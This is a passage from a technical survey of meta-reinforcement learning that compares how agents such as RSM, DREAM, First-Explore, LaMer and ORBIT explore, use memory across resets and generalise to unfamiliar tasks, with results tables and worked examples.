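The policy receives the belief's expected reward weights, $\bar{w}$, but not the uncertainty about them, because You and Kurniawati found that including it made training unstable. If every reward so far was zero, the formula gives $\bar{w} = 0$ whatever the agent has tried. A robot that has burnt a dinner therefore gets the same estimate of the reward weights as one that has not yet cooked. A policy that tries the oven under these conditions will keep trying it, unless its estimate of the dynamics happens to reflect the earlier attempt.

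GLiBRL nevertheless did well on its benchmarks, where rewards usually give the agent frequent feedback. On MuJoCo, it matched or outperformed RL², VariBAD and a transformer-based agent with a tenth of their training steps, but it used SAC and they used PPO. The fairer comparison is with PEARL, which also used SAC and trained for the same number of steps. GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times PEARL's. You and Kurniawati argue that the PPO-based agents cannot easily switch to SAC, because their encoders depend on the order of the data. However, Humplik and colleagues had already trained recurrent agents off-policy, with the help of the information bottleneck, and so had Ni and colleagues.

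On ML10 and ML45, a version with 45 training tasks, GLiBRL used PPO too, which removes that difference. It had the highest overall success rate on both. The tuning was still unequal:

- You and Kurniawati reran MAML and RL² with what they considered a stronger implementation.
- They wrote their own version of VariBAD for these tasks, but kept settings from its official code, which did not include the benchmark.
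- They took the scores of the remaining opponents from an earlier paper.
- For GLiBRL itself, they compared several task representations and sizes on ML10, and used the simpler noise model on ML10 and the fuller one on ML45, which matches where each succeeded more often.

Their comparison of representations also showed that rescaling the expected weights to nearly unit length produced most of the improvement on ML10. Rescaling removes most of the information that the vector's length could give the policy about the amount of evidence. As with VariBAD's reward-only decoder, the agent trained better with less information about the task.

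GLiBRL's lead on ML10 was also uneven across tasks. You and Kurniawati ranked seven methods on each of the five test tasks throughout training. MAML, which has neither a recurrent memory nor an explicit belief, had a better average rank than GLiBRL, 2.25 against 2.50. On ML45, GLiBRL had the better average rank, 2.32 against 2.48 for MAML.

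## Experiments on resets, the number of episodes and which rewards count

The comparisons so far mostly changed the agent's design. Other experiments change the meta-episode by varying how many episodes it contains, what the agent's memory keeps at a reset, and which rewards count towards the objective.

An agent can explore badly in such an experiment because its training objective favours a policy that explores little, as total reward does in the oven kitchen with two dinners, or because training fails to find the exploring policy that the objective favours. To tell these cases apart, we can take a policy that explores better and score it under the agent's training objective. If it scores higher than the agent's policy, the objective favoured better exploration and the optimisation failed. An agent can also fail because it is run for longer than it was in training.

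### More episodes than in training

Duan and colleagues trained their recurrent agent to find a target in small mazes, which it saw from a first-person view. Each meta-episode was two episodes of up to 250 steps in the same maze. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, lost 0.04 for every step, and lost a further 0.001 for bumping into a wall. They then tested it for five episodes per maze in new small mazes and in mazes larger than any it had trained on, where episodes could last up to 1,000 steps.

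| Episode | Steps to target, small mazes | Success, small mazes | Steps to target, large mazes | Success, large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% |

In small mazes, the second attempt took a quarter fewer steps than the first. The later attempts were a little slower again and lost about a third of that gain. An ideal agent would not slow down, because in the third episode it knows at least as much about the maze as it did in the second. But training never included a third episode, so nothing in it taught the network to keep its memory of the target for that long. (The step counts cover successful attempts only, and they come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.)

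The agent was also imperfect within the two episodes it trained on. In 8.3% of small mazes its second path was longer than its first, and in some of these it seemed to forget the target and search again. Remembering the target would have saved steps and raised the total reward, so the forgetting is a failure of optimisation. Duan and colleagues likewise expected better outer learning algorithms to improve the results.

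In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran trained agents for 4,000 steps on one task, eight times as long as in training. One of their tests was the search for a hidden key and door, which takes place in a dark room. In another, called MazeRunner, the agent must reach three goals in order in a hidden maze, without knowing which action moves it in which direction. They compared several kinds of memory:

- A recurrent network compresses everything into a small vector.
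- A full-history transformer stores every step.
- Memo, an earlier method, adds a short summary to its store after every 32 steps or so.
- Their own method, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), stores up to 32 recent steps exactly. When this buffer is full, it rewrites a single short summary of everything so far and empties the buffer.
- A sliding window keeps only the last 40 steps.

All agents had the same inputs, learning algorithm and amount of training. The results below are averages over three training runs and 256 new tasks.

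| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 steps | MazeRunner goals, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Recurrent network | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Sliding window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| RSM trained without a summary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

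In the dark room, the top four memories performed similarly over the first 500 steps, the length used in training. Over the last 500 steps, RSM completed more than four times as many doors as Memo. RSM was also close to the best possible result, since an agent that knew the layout would complete just under 50 doors in that time if the start, key and door were in random cells.

The full-history transformer did worse than agents that kept a fraction of its records, although more information should never hurt an ideal agent. Its memory contained the evidence, but the network had never learned to use a history of thousands of steps. The sliding-window agent was also run at time steps beyond any in its training, so the collapse in its performance doesn't show how much it lost by discarding older records.

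MazeRunner is a harsher test of resets because each training run contained only one attempt, so the agents first faced repeated attempts on the same map during testing. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with each agent's memory wiped at every reset. This lowered RSM's score in the last 500 steps from 26.6 goals to 22.2 and the recurrent network's from 19.1 to 15.7, so both had carried something useful across resets without having trained on any. Memo's score rose from 1.8 to 22.2, so its accumulated summaries had been lowering its score. Wiping made no difference to the full-history transformer, which scored 0.7, and the experiment does not show why it scored so low.

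Wang and colleagues also tried a version of RSM that adds each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it. On MazeRunner it scored 5.0 goals with its memory and 21.2 when they wiped that memory. Its summary had grown to tens of times the size of RSM's. Zintgraf and colleagues suspected that their plain recurrent agent's memory became unstable beyond its trained length. These results fit that suspicion but don't prove that the growth caused the decline.

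### What the memory carries across a reset

Replacing an agent's memory can show whether its decisions depend on what that memory contains. Partway through a task in the dark room, Wang and colleagues swapped RSM's summary for one from a different room. On its next attempt, the agent went first to the other room's key position far more often than it did with its own summary. It also completed fewer doors in the rest of the task than an agent whose summary they had cleared once.

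The swap is stronger evidence than decoding a belief from a network's internal state, because a network may store information it never uses. Here the agent acted on what the summary contained. But the swap doesn't show that the summary holds probabilities, since a stored position would have the same effect.

Clearing the summary every time the buffer filled removed its benefit in all four test environments. In some of them, the agent did worse than one trained without a summary, because it had learned to rely on the summary and had no other strategy.

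Wang and colleagues also changed the dark room's layout every 500 steps without resetting the memory. RSM completed at least one door in 34% of the later layouts. When it found one, it usually repeated it, for an average of 9.4 doors per layout. The version without a summary found a door in 72% of layouts but could not retain the route, and averaged 1.9. Agents with the other memories that carried over the old layout found a door in at most 15% of layouts.

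The formulation explains why an agent might keep searching in the old places. In training, the key never moved within a meta-episode, so an ideal belief would assign zero probability to the key moving. If it does move, the agent faces a problem it did not learn to solve. The change in MazeRunner was milder, because each new maze kept the same hidden link between actions and directions. RSM still reached 23.0 goals per 500 steps on the fourth map, while the full-history transformer reached 0.4 and Memo reached 2.0.

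An agent can also treat the two timescales separately. The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) has a detailed memory that starts afresh at each reset, and one stored summary of each finished episode. The detailed memory is a small model that takes a gradient step at every time step to fit what the agent has just experienced. The agent can look back over the summaries without reprocessing every earlier step.

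To find out what the detailed memory contributed, Najar and colleagues switched off its gradient steps but kept the episode summaries. In the test task, a robot arm had to push an object to a hidden goal. Success in the first episode fell sharply, as expected with no earlier episode to draw on. The agent improved over later episodes but was still behind the full version after 25, so the summaries did not make up for poor learning within each episode.

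In a maze where only the goal gave a reward, Najar and colleagues' agent visited 45% of the accessible area, compared with 25% and 33% for two transformer-based agents. One of those two covered the same area in consecutive episodes (an overlap of 1.000). High overlap does not always mean bad exploration, because an agent that has found the goal should take the same route again. But this transformer-based agent also needed 373 steps per episode on average, compared with 195 for Najar and colleagues' agent, which suggests that much of its repetition was wasted.

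### Leaving exploratory rewards out of the objective

Stadie and colleagues tested whether agents explore better if the rewards of their first few episodes don't count. They used E-RL², their variant of the recurrent agent, which leaves those rewards out of its training returns.

Their main test, Krazy World, is a grid with eight kinds of tile. Some give a reward, some kill the agent and some make it slide. The colours of the tiles and the effects of the controls can change from one task to the next, so the agent has to work out both. Stadie and colleagues gave the agent three episodes to explore, then measured its reward in the fourth and fifth. E-RL² had the best final performance of the methods they compared, while the ordinary recurrent agent did poorly and its results varied greatly between runs. They saw the ordinary agent find one rewarding tile and then stop exploring. In 20-by-20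 mazes, E-RL² solved many and the ordinary agent solved only a few.

We cannot tell from these scores whether the ordinary agent had the wrong objective or failed to optimise it. It trained on the reward from all five episodes, but the test counted only the last two. A policy that gave up reward in the first three episodes to earn more in the last two could score higher on this test and still have a lower total. To settle the question, we would need the agents' total rewards over all five episodes.

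Stadie and colleagues found a clearer fault in MAML. Let $\theta$ be its starting weights, $\bar\tau$ an exploratory episode with those weights, $\theta'$ the weights after the agent has learned from it, and $\tau$ a later episode with return $G(\tau)$. Only the later return counts, and its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau) \;+\; G(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta}(\bar\tau) \,\big].$$

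The first term improves how the agent acts after adapting. The second makes an exploratory episode more likely if a high return followed it. The original version of MAML had a sound objective but used only the first term of its gradient, so exploration got no credit for the information it supplied.

Adding the missing term gives E-MAML, which learned faster than MAML in Krazy World but reached similar final performance. A weakness of the term is that it gives every action in the exploratory episode the same credit, whether or not the action revealed anything. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a later analysis by Rothfuss and colleagues, in which E-MAML explored better than MAML but had difficulty assigning credit to individual actions.

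### When a safe option blocks exploration

Total reward can fail in training even when it clearly favours exploring. In the saucepan kitchen, an agent that opens a door in the first of ten episodes and then always chooses the right one earns 9.5 on average, while the saucepan earns 8. But an agent early in training does not yet use its memory reliably. If it opens a door first and afterwards picks the right one with probability $c$, its expected total is

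$$0.5 + 9c.$$

This exceeds 8 only if $c$ is above about 0.83. An untrained agent that chooses doors at random has $c = 0.5$ and earns 5. Training therefore pushes it towards the saucepan. Once it stops opening doors, it gets no more practice using what it finds behind them, so $c$ never rises.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, tested this mechanism on a bandit with 100 pulls. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The average reward across the other levers is 0, but some are much better than the first. Four of five runs of Duan and colleagues' method learned to pull only the first lever, for a total reward of exactly 50. The average total over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling.

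In a second version of the bandit, the first lever pays 0 instead of 0.5. The same method then learned to explore and achieved a high total, even though no pull pays more than it would in the first version. The two versions differ only in what the agent gives up by exploring. The failure in the first version was therefore in the optimisation, not the objective, since exploring there earns more than twice as much total reward as the safe lever.

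Norman and Clune avoid the trap by training two policies. One is trained to maximize reward in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The other explores, and training reinforces an exploratory episode if the first policy then beats its best return so far, regardless of the reward collected while exploring. After training, Norman and Clune test different numbers of exploratory episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. On the bandit, this combination earned 127.7.

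Their second test was a dark grid where each hidden item gives a random reward between −4 and 2. The average reward is −1, but a third of the items are good and give an average of 1. Trying an item therefore loses 1 on average at first and gains an expected $\tfrac13$ in each later episode, so the agent needs more than three later episodes to come out ahead. Over ten episodes, their method earned 2.0. VariBAD and the plain recurrent agent each earned 0.2 and hardly moved. HyperX, which builds on VariBAD and adds a temporary bonus for visiting new states, earned −0.2. When every item gave a reward between 0 and 2, all three comparison methods moved about and collected a reasonable amount.

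The last test was a maze with three visible objects, each with a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and a 70% chance of giving a reward of -1. In all five runs, VariBAD and the plain recurrent agent learned to spin on the spot, for a total reward of 0. In Duan and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, every step carried a penalty of 0.04 whether the agent searched or stood still, so there was no safe way to avoid exploring. This may be why training on total reward worked there.

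Norman and Clune's method earned 0.47 in this maze, where they put the most any agent could earn at 0.64. Working backwards as in the oven problem gives the same 0.64 for four episodes: try one object, try a second if the first is bad, then give up. An agent that explores for one episode only and then stops exploring can earn at most

$$-0.4 + 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5.$$

The method switches from exploring to exploiting after a fixed number of episodes, whatever it has found. That rule probably explains most of the shortfall.

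Norman and Clune's method also did better when exploring did not require giving up reward, so part of its advantage comes from something else, perhaps its different network and training procedure. They also left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because both did badly even without the safe lever. Comparing one method's results with and without that sacrifice therefore gives stronger evidence than comparing different methods.

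### Free exploration does not solve the training problem

Suppose that only the last episode in the saucepan kitchen counts. Opening a door in the first episode no longer loses any reward. But an agent that chooses doors at random in the last episode earns 0.5 there, so it will first learn to use the saucepan, which earns 0.8. After that, nothing it discovers in the first episode affects its reward, so it has no incentive to open a door there until it can use the result in the last episode.

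*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. An agent must exploit well before training can measure the value of exploring, yet it can learn to exploit only with the information that exploring provides. The proposed method, DREAM, breaks the circle with task labels that are available only in training:

1. A network turns the label into a short description of the task. The exploitation policy receives this description and learns to act on it, so it does not have to wait for good exploration.
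2. An information bottleneck penalises the description for carrying details that do not help. In the two-cabinet kitchens, it would keep the pan's position and drop the colour of the walls.
3. The exploration policy learns to produce episodes from which the same description can be recovered. It has a reason to open a cabinet but none to inspect the walls.

At test time, the exploratory episode replaces the label. The paper proves that the two training objectives together lead to optimal exploration and exploitation, given flexible enough policies and enough training data. In a simple example, it also proves that joint training needs more samples than DREAM, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

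DREAM's returns were 90% higher than those of earlier methods on problems that included finding objects in a 3D world. One of those methods, E-RL², also ignores the rewards of exploratory episodes, so leaving those rewards out was not enough to make an agent learn to explore well. DREAM also uses task labels, which E-RL² does not. But labels alone cannot explain DREAM's higher returns, because another of the earlier methods, IMPORT, uses them too and still did worse. Unlike DREAM, IMPORT trains exploration and exploitation together.

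### Choosing which rewards should count

The objective should reflect what the rewards mean in the application, even if another objective is easier to train on. The choice of objective matters most when the meta-episode is short. In the oven kitchen, the total-reward and free-exploration objectives favour different behaviour with two dinners but not with three.

Total reward suits a shop that recommends products to new customers, because a customer who gets bad recommendations on the first visit may not come back. It also suits a robot that learns in somebody's home, where its mistakes affect the people who live there, for example by spoiling their dinner. Free exploration suits a robot that has an afternoon to look through the cupboards before it starts work, or a program that can practise on a copy of the system it will later run.

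Another advantage of total reward is that the agent learns to get each piece of information with the least loss of reward. If the robot can test the oven with a slice of bread or a whole dinner, it has no reason to prefer the bread when exploratory rewards don't count in training. Norman and Clune acknowledge that their exploring policy might damage a kitchen or endanger people because it ignores negative rewards, and they suggest adding a penalty for unsafe actions. Giving exploratory rewards a small weight instead of none would also make the robot choose the bread.

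A method can aim for total reward without training on it directly. Norman and Clune train their policies on other objectives and use total reward only to decide how long to explore. But their exploring policy learns only to help the next exploitation episode, so it may neglect an experiment that would help later in combination with another. They suggest giving the policy credit for all later exploitation episodes.

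### Discounting between episodes

A discount between episodes is a compromise between counting only the current episode and counting all of them equally. Jiang and colleagues used one in LaMer, their method for training language models over up to three attempts with a written reflection after each failure. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same learning algorithm on single attempts. Both agents used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts must run one after another.

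They tested Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the simulated web shop. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Environment | Trained on | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | up to three attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
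| Minesweeper | up to three attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Web shop | up to three attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The LaMer agent solved 40% of the Minesweeper boards it had failed on the first attempt when it tried them again, while the other agent solved 6% of those it had failed. The LaMer agent did worse on the first attempt in Minesweeper and the web shop, as we would expect if it gave up some immediate success for information. It did no worse on the first attempt in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. The paper's abstract swaps the gains for Minesweeper and the web shop.

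That pattern is some evidence of exploration, but it did not hold for a second model. With Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer did better than the other agent on first attempts at Minesweeper, 47.7% against 39.1%. So cross-episode training may also improve general play, and an agent that explores does not necessarily do worse on its first attempt.

The agent that trained on single attempts had no access to its earlier attempts in these tests, which could explain why it did not improve. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested it again with the earlier attempts and reflections in its memory. Its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% in Sokoban and 60.4% in Minesweeper, but fell to 74.0% in the web shop. LaMer was still ahead by 8 to 15 points. The single-attempt agent never practised seeking useful information or using it after a reset, and this gap combines the effects of both.

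If we ignore the discount within episodes and keep only $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, the one between them, the objective is proportional to

$$p_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, p_2 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, p_3,$$

where $p_n$ is the probability that the first success comes on attempt $n$. For Minesweeper, the figures in the table give the LaMer agent a higher value than the single-attempt agent whenever $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is above about 0.36. At the default of 0.6, the values are 0.60 and 0.54. The weaker first attempt was therefore a good trade under the objective that LaMer optimises.

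With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 1$, the expression is the probability of success within three attempts, the measure Jiang and colleagues used to compare discount factors. A perfect optimiser would therefore score best with no discount between episodes. But in Sokoban and the web shop, a discount factor of 0.6 worked better than higher values, so the lower factor must have helped the training itself. One possible reason is that rewards from later attempts are a noisy signal for early actions, and discounting reduces that noise.

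The agent did better with less of its history in memory, as with the full-history transformer in the dark room. With only its reflections to read, it solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles, 80.5% of Minesweeper boards and 92.8% of web shop tasks within three attempts. Adding the full record of earlier attempts lowered these figures to 55.9%, 74.4% and 89.1%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections alone give more concise and focused guidance.

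## Experiments on unfamiliar tasks and tasks that change

In most of the experiments so far, the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A robot at work may meet stranger ones. Suppose it has trained only in kitchens whose ovens run up to 20 degrees too hot or too cold. A new kitchen can then be unfamiliar in three ways:

- It is a new draw from the training distribution, with an oven that runs 7 degrees too hot.
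- It has a parameter outside the training range, with an oven that runs 60 degrees too hot.
- It is a new kind of task, with a wood fire instead of an oven.

An agent that is optimal for the training distribution is also the best choice, on average, for new tasks drawn from that distribution. This guarantee does not extend to kitchens with the very hot oven or the wood fire. The agent's prior gives such kitchens zero probability, so the theorems on wrong priors do not rule out even the largest possible loss.

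### An ant trained in one direction

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) describes such a failure in a recurrent agent like Duan and colleagues'. The agent learned to make a simulated four-legged ant walk to goals that were all to the ant's right. When the goal was on the left, the ant still walked right, but more slowly.

Alver and Precup write that this result is expected under their view of the agent's memory. If the memory acts as a belief about the current task, an agent that never trained on leftward goals cannot compute the right belief when the goal is to the left.

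A small example shows what such an agent might do. A robot in a corridor was trained on goals 1 to 5 cells to the right of the start, but the real goal is 3 cells to the left. The reward at each position is minus the distance to the goal, and the robot assumes this reward is slightly noisy. It heads for the training goal that best fits the rewards it has received, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

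The reward at the start is −3, which fits a goal 3 cells to the right. After one step to the right, the reward is −4, and the best-fitting goal moves to 4 cells from the start. After the next step, it moves to 5. The robot reaches the end of the range before the nearest goal, 1 cell from the start, becomes the best fit, and then it turns back. It never goes left of the start because it doesn't consider any goals there possible. A much cruder rule, turning round whenever the reward fell, would have taken the robot to the goal.

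The belief account therefore makes a falsifiable prediction. An agent of this kind should choose among the behaviours that suited its training tasks, even when its rewards keep getting worse. The ant's direction is consistent with this, but the account does not explain why the ant slowed down. Alver and Precup also gave their explanation three years after the result, so the result does not test it.

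A proper test would add leftward goals to the training set and change nothing else. *Evolved Policy Gradients* reports a similar test with a different robot. A cheetah trained to run both forwards and backwards found the required direction almost at once. The paper attributes this speed to system identification, in which the agent works out which task it is in, and adds that an agent that learns this quickly generalizes less well.

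Agents do not always fail so completely outside their training range. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared agents on robots with fixed and with varied physical parameters. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, one agent succeeded 85.5% of the time when trained and tested on a single fixed version. It scored 39.7 for interpolation, inside the varied range, and 10.4 for extrapolation. Some of the drop probably occurred because the agent had no memory and so could not use its history to work out which robot it was controlling. Across the study, agents trained on varied environments usually did fairly well in similar ones without any special mechanism.

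### New positions and new kinds of task in Meta-World

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected in *Meta-World* that researchers were testing meta-reinforcement learning on very narrow families of tasks, such as one robot running at different speeds. They argued that an agent that has never encountered a door is unlikely to learn quickly how to open one. Their benchmark has 50 kinds of manipulation task for one simulated arm, and the positions of objects and goals vary within each kind.

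The easiest mode, ML1, uses a single kind of task. The agent trains on 50 random arrangements of object and goal and faces 50 others at test. ML10 and ML45 train the agent on 10 and 45 kinds of task, respectively, and test it on new but related kinds. *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) gives the example of an agent that has learned to close a drawer and must now open one.

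Alver and Precup attribute the recurrent agent's poor early results on ML1, like the ant's, to not having trained on the test tasks. This explanation doesn't fit ML1, where the test arrangements are new draws from the training distribution. Nearly every experiment in this field tests on new draws, and agents often do well. The explanation would also make the recurrent agent's failure on ML1 inevitable, but in the updated version of their paper, Yu and colleagues found that it generalized best of the methods they tried there.

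The argument applies better to ML10, where the recurrent agent succeeded in 86.9% of attempts on the training tasks and 35.8% on the test tasks. This gap could arise because the test tasks come from a different distribution, or because they come from the same distribution and the agent has seen too little of it. Each explanation involves a different assumption of the formulation, and the scores are not enough to tell which is right. Yu and colleagues' problem statement assumes a single distribution. Under that assumption, each kind of task is one draw, and ten draws are very few, however many positions the agent practises within each kind.

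The two older methods still lagged behind newer ones in 2025. *Meta-World+* (2025) reran MAML and the recurrent agent on ML10 and ML45, with both sets of reward functions that the benchmark has used, and described their performance as modest. It noted that current methods do better on new positions in ML1 than on the few, very different kinds of task in ML10 and ML45, and it called for benchmarks with a level of task variation between the two.

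In 2026, Najar and colleagues reported success rates above 50% on the kinds of task reserved for testing in both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of the other methods they ran. A robot can therefore now succeed at a kind of task it never trained on, such as opening a drawer, but the best of these agents still fails on a large share of attempts.

It is less clear that these scores measure inference about a hidden task. In ML10 and ML45 the agent sees the goal, so only the kind of task is hidden, and Najar and colleagues describe the kinds as easy to distinguish once learned. When they switched off the gradient steps in their agent's detailed memory, its ML10 score hardly changed. When they removed the summaries of earlier episodes instead, success on the test kinds stayed at around 30%. I would read this as what Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP, because the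 agent can see that it faces a drawer but has to learn from its first attempts how drawers respond when pulled.

Najar and colleagues also tried other kinds of within-episode memory in the same agent. All of them learned the ML10 training tasks well, but two common recurrent designs did much worse on the test tasks than the gradient-step memory and a simplified transformer. The POMDP objective measures only return on the training distribution, so policies with equal training return can perform very differently on other tasks.

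### Alchemy and the Adaptive Agent

Alchemy is a game in which potions change stones according to hidden rules, and the agent has to discover the rules by experiment. Alver and Precup cite a result in which a memory-based agent did about as well as a random policy unless it learned the task's identity during training. They attribute the poor performance to the game's complexity, which prevents the agent from forming an accurate belief.

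This explanation differs from the one given for the ant. In that case the belief did not cover the new task, while here the agent has failed to learn to infer tasks of a kind it trained on. Together, the two explanations let the belief account accommodate failures on both new and familiar tasks. But the account does not predict the Alchemy result, because it does not specify beforehand how complex a game must be for inference to fail.

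Later work suggests that the difficulty lay in training. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, learned to discover rules inspired by Alchemy. When objects meet a rule's condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, they vanish and others appear. The environment can hide a whole rule, one of its objects or the relation between them. Networks that could access stored memories learned to adapt in this environment, but a plain recurrent network did not.

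The Adaptive Agents Team tested its agent on 1,000 newly drawn tasks whose goals, rules and layouts were absent from training. Extra episodes improved its final-episode score on more than 80% of them. With only one episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes. LaMer, by contrast, succeeded somewhat less often on its first attempt in Minesweeper than its single-episode counterpart. One likely reason is that the Adaptive Agent is given the number of episodes in advance, so it need not explore when there is only one.

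One input gives the agent the number of episodes remaining, up to five, and a separate flag marks anything above five. Training used at most six episodes, so if the count leaves out the current episode, the flag was never on. At test, the agent still kept improving with up to 13 episodes, but no further. Raising the training maximum to 24 and lengthening the memory to match let it adapt over much longer runs, but lengthening the memory alone did not help.

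The team tested the effect of a wider task distribution by training agents of the same size on two pools of tasks. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, for 200 million tasks, and the larger combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, for 25 billion. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on the test tasks, especially those where agents did worst, and the gain was greater for the larger network.

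Billions of tasks can still lack variety. The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand, on which the agent improved over successive episodes about as quickly as human players. People could solve a few that the agent could not. One of these requires using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare among the training tasks. A task that almost never occurs in training is effectively outside the distribution, even if its probability is not zero.

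The agent coped better with an unfamiliar kind of history. In one experiment, a teacher that had already trained on the task played the first episode, and the agent then took over with that episode in its memory. In every later episode, the agent scored higher than it did without the demonstration, though it did not match the teacher. The teacher's choices were evidence about the task, but the agent had never been trained to use demonstrations.

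### Language models on unseen games

Lin and colleagues asked whether a language model can learn to explore in general, rather than in one game. Their method, ORBIT, trains a model on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and a form of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed, hidden habits. Each game has 512 instances, and the model plays three episodes of each instance with the full history so far in its context.

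The test uses two games that were not in training, with 256 instances of each. In Maze, the model sees only the four cells around it and has nine moves per episode to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per episode to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it receives the number of digits in the right place and the number that are correct but misplaced. The maze or code stays the same for all three episodes.

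For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on single episodes of the same five games. The table gives success in the third episode.

| Game | Untrained model | Trained on single episodes | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games. The model trained on single episodes soon levelled off or got worse.

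For Mastermind, we can check whether the improvement really came from memory. There are 120 possible codes. The reply to the first guess sorts them into nine groups, of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18, 18, 27 and 36 codes. Within a group, the second guess can find one code, and the third can find one more for each of the eight other possible replies, so two guesses find at most nine codes. Adding up the groups gives

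$$1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 5 \times 9 = 57,$$

or 47.5% of the codes. No player who forgets earlier episodes can do better than this on average. ORBIT's 59% is well above it, by more than three times the sampling error for 256 codes, so the model must have carried information across resets. It was still far from ideal play, since nine guesses are more than enough to find any code.

The evidence from Maze is weaker. After failing in the first episode, the ORBIT model visited an average of 4.69 new cells in the second, against 4.11 for the single-episode model and 1.64 for the untrained one. Most of the increase over the untrained model was therefore also present after single-episode training. The models were also compared on different mazes, because each model's average includes only the mazes it had failed.

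Lin and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better, especially in the third episode. The gains were small in the first episode, where the largest model sometimes did worse than a smaller one. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spend the first episode gathering information, which would be worthwhile under an objective that counts all three episodes. For this comparison, they used the checkpoint of each model with the highest third-episode success on the test games, which probably inflates the scores somewhat.

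Averaged over the two games, the 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 running at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model from December 2025, had not been trained to use repeated attempts, so the result shows how much a small model can gain from such training.

The skill carried over from only five games, fewer kinds of task than the ten in ML10. This may be because a language model begins with a broad prior. Its earlier training text presumably covered mazes and code-breaking, even though these games were not part of its reinforcement learning. The similarity between Mastermind and Wordle, which both mark correct and misplaced symbols, is a less likely explanation, because the single-episode model also trained on Wordle and became worse at Mastermind.

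Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes so that the complete history would fit in Qwen3's context of 32,768 tokens. A game of Wordle can take ten guesses, or 30 over three episodes, which leaves about 1,100 tokens per guess for the prompt, the reasoning and the reply. During training, a run that exceeded the limit received no reward, even for earlier successes, which gave the model an incentive unrelated to the games to keep its reasoning short.

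### When the hidden task changes

For all these agents, the task stayed the same until the end of the meta-episode. When Wang and colleagues changed a room's layout without clearing their agents' memories, most did badly in the new layout.

The two-cabinet kitchen shows why training scores give no warning of this. One robot repeats whatever worked last time and switches doors after a failure. Another finds the pan in the first episode and opens that door for ever after. As long as the pan stays put, both behave identically and earn 9.5 over ten episodes. Now suppose that somebody moves the pan to the other cabinet with probability 0.1 between episodes. The robot that follows the latest result earns

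$$0.5 + 9 \times 0.9 = 8.6,$$

while the one that trusts its first discovery earns

$$0.5 + \sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8^k\right) \approx 6.7.$$

Training in fixed kitchens gives no reason to prefer either robot. If pans also moved during training, their movement would become part of the POMDP's transition rule, and the first robot would earn more total reward.

Change also reduces the value of exploring. Return to the oven that is good with probability 0.3, and suppose that the owner replaces it between dinners with probability $c$ and tells the robot when this happens. What the robot has learned is worth 0.15 per dinner until the next replacement, so in an endless run, trying each new oven pays if

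$$0.15 \times \frac{1-c}{c} > 0.2, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad c < \tfrac{3}{7}.$$

An oven must last at least two and a third dinners on average, the same break-even point as for a fixed number of dinners. If the owner doesn't mention the replacement, the robot also has to notice it, which it cannot do while using the hob.

In some recent work, agents train on changing tasks but are told about each change. In *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, each robot's controller practises following commands, such as a target speed, that switch within a single run. Switches are rare or absent at first and become more frequent as the controller improves. The controller receives every command, so it can react to a change without having to detect it.

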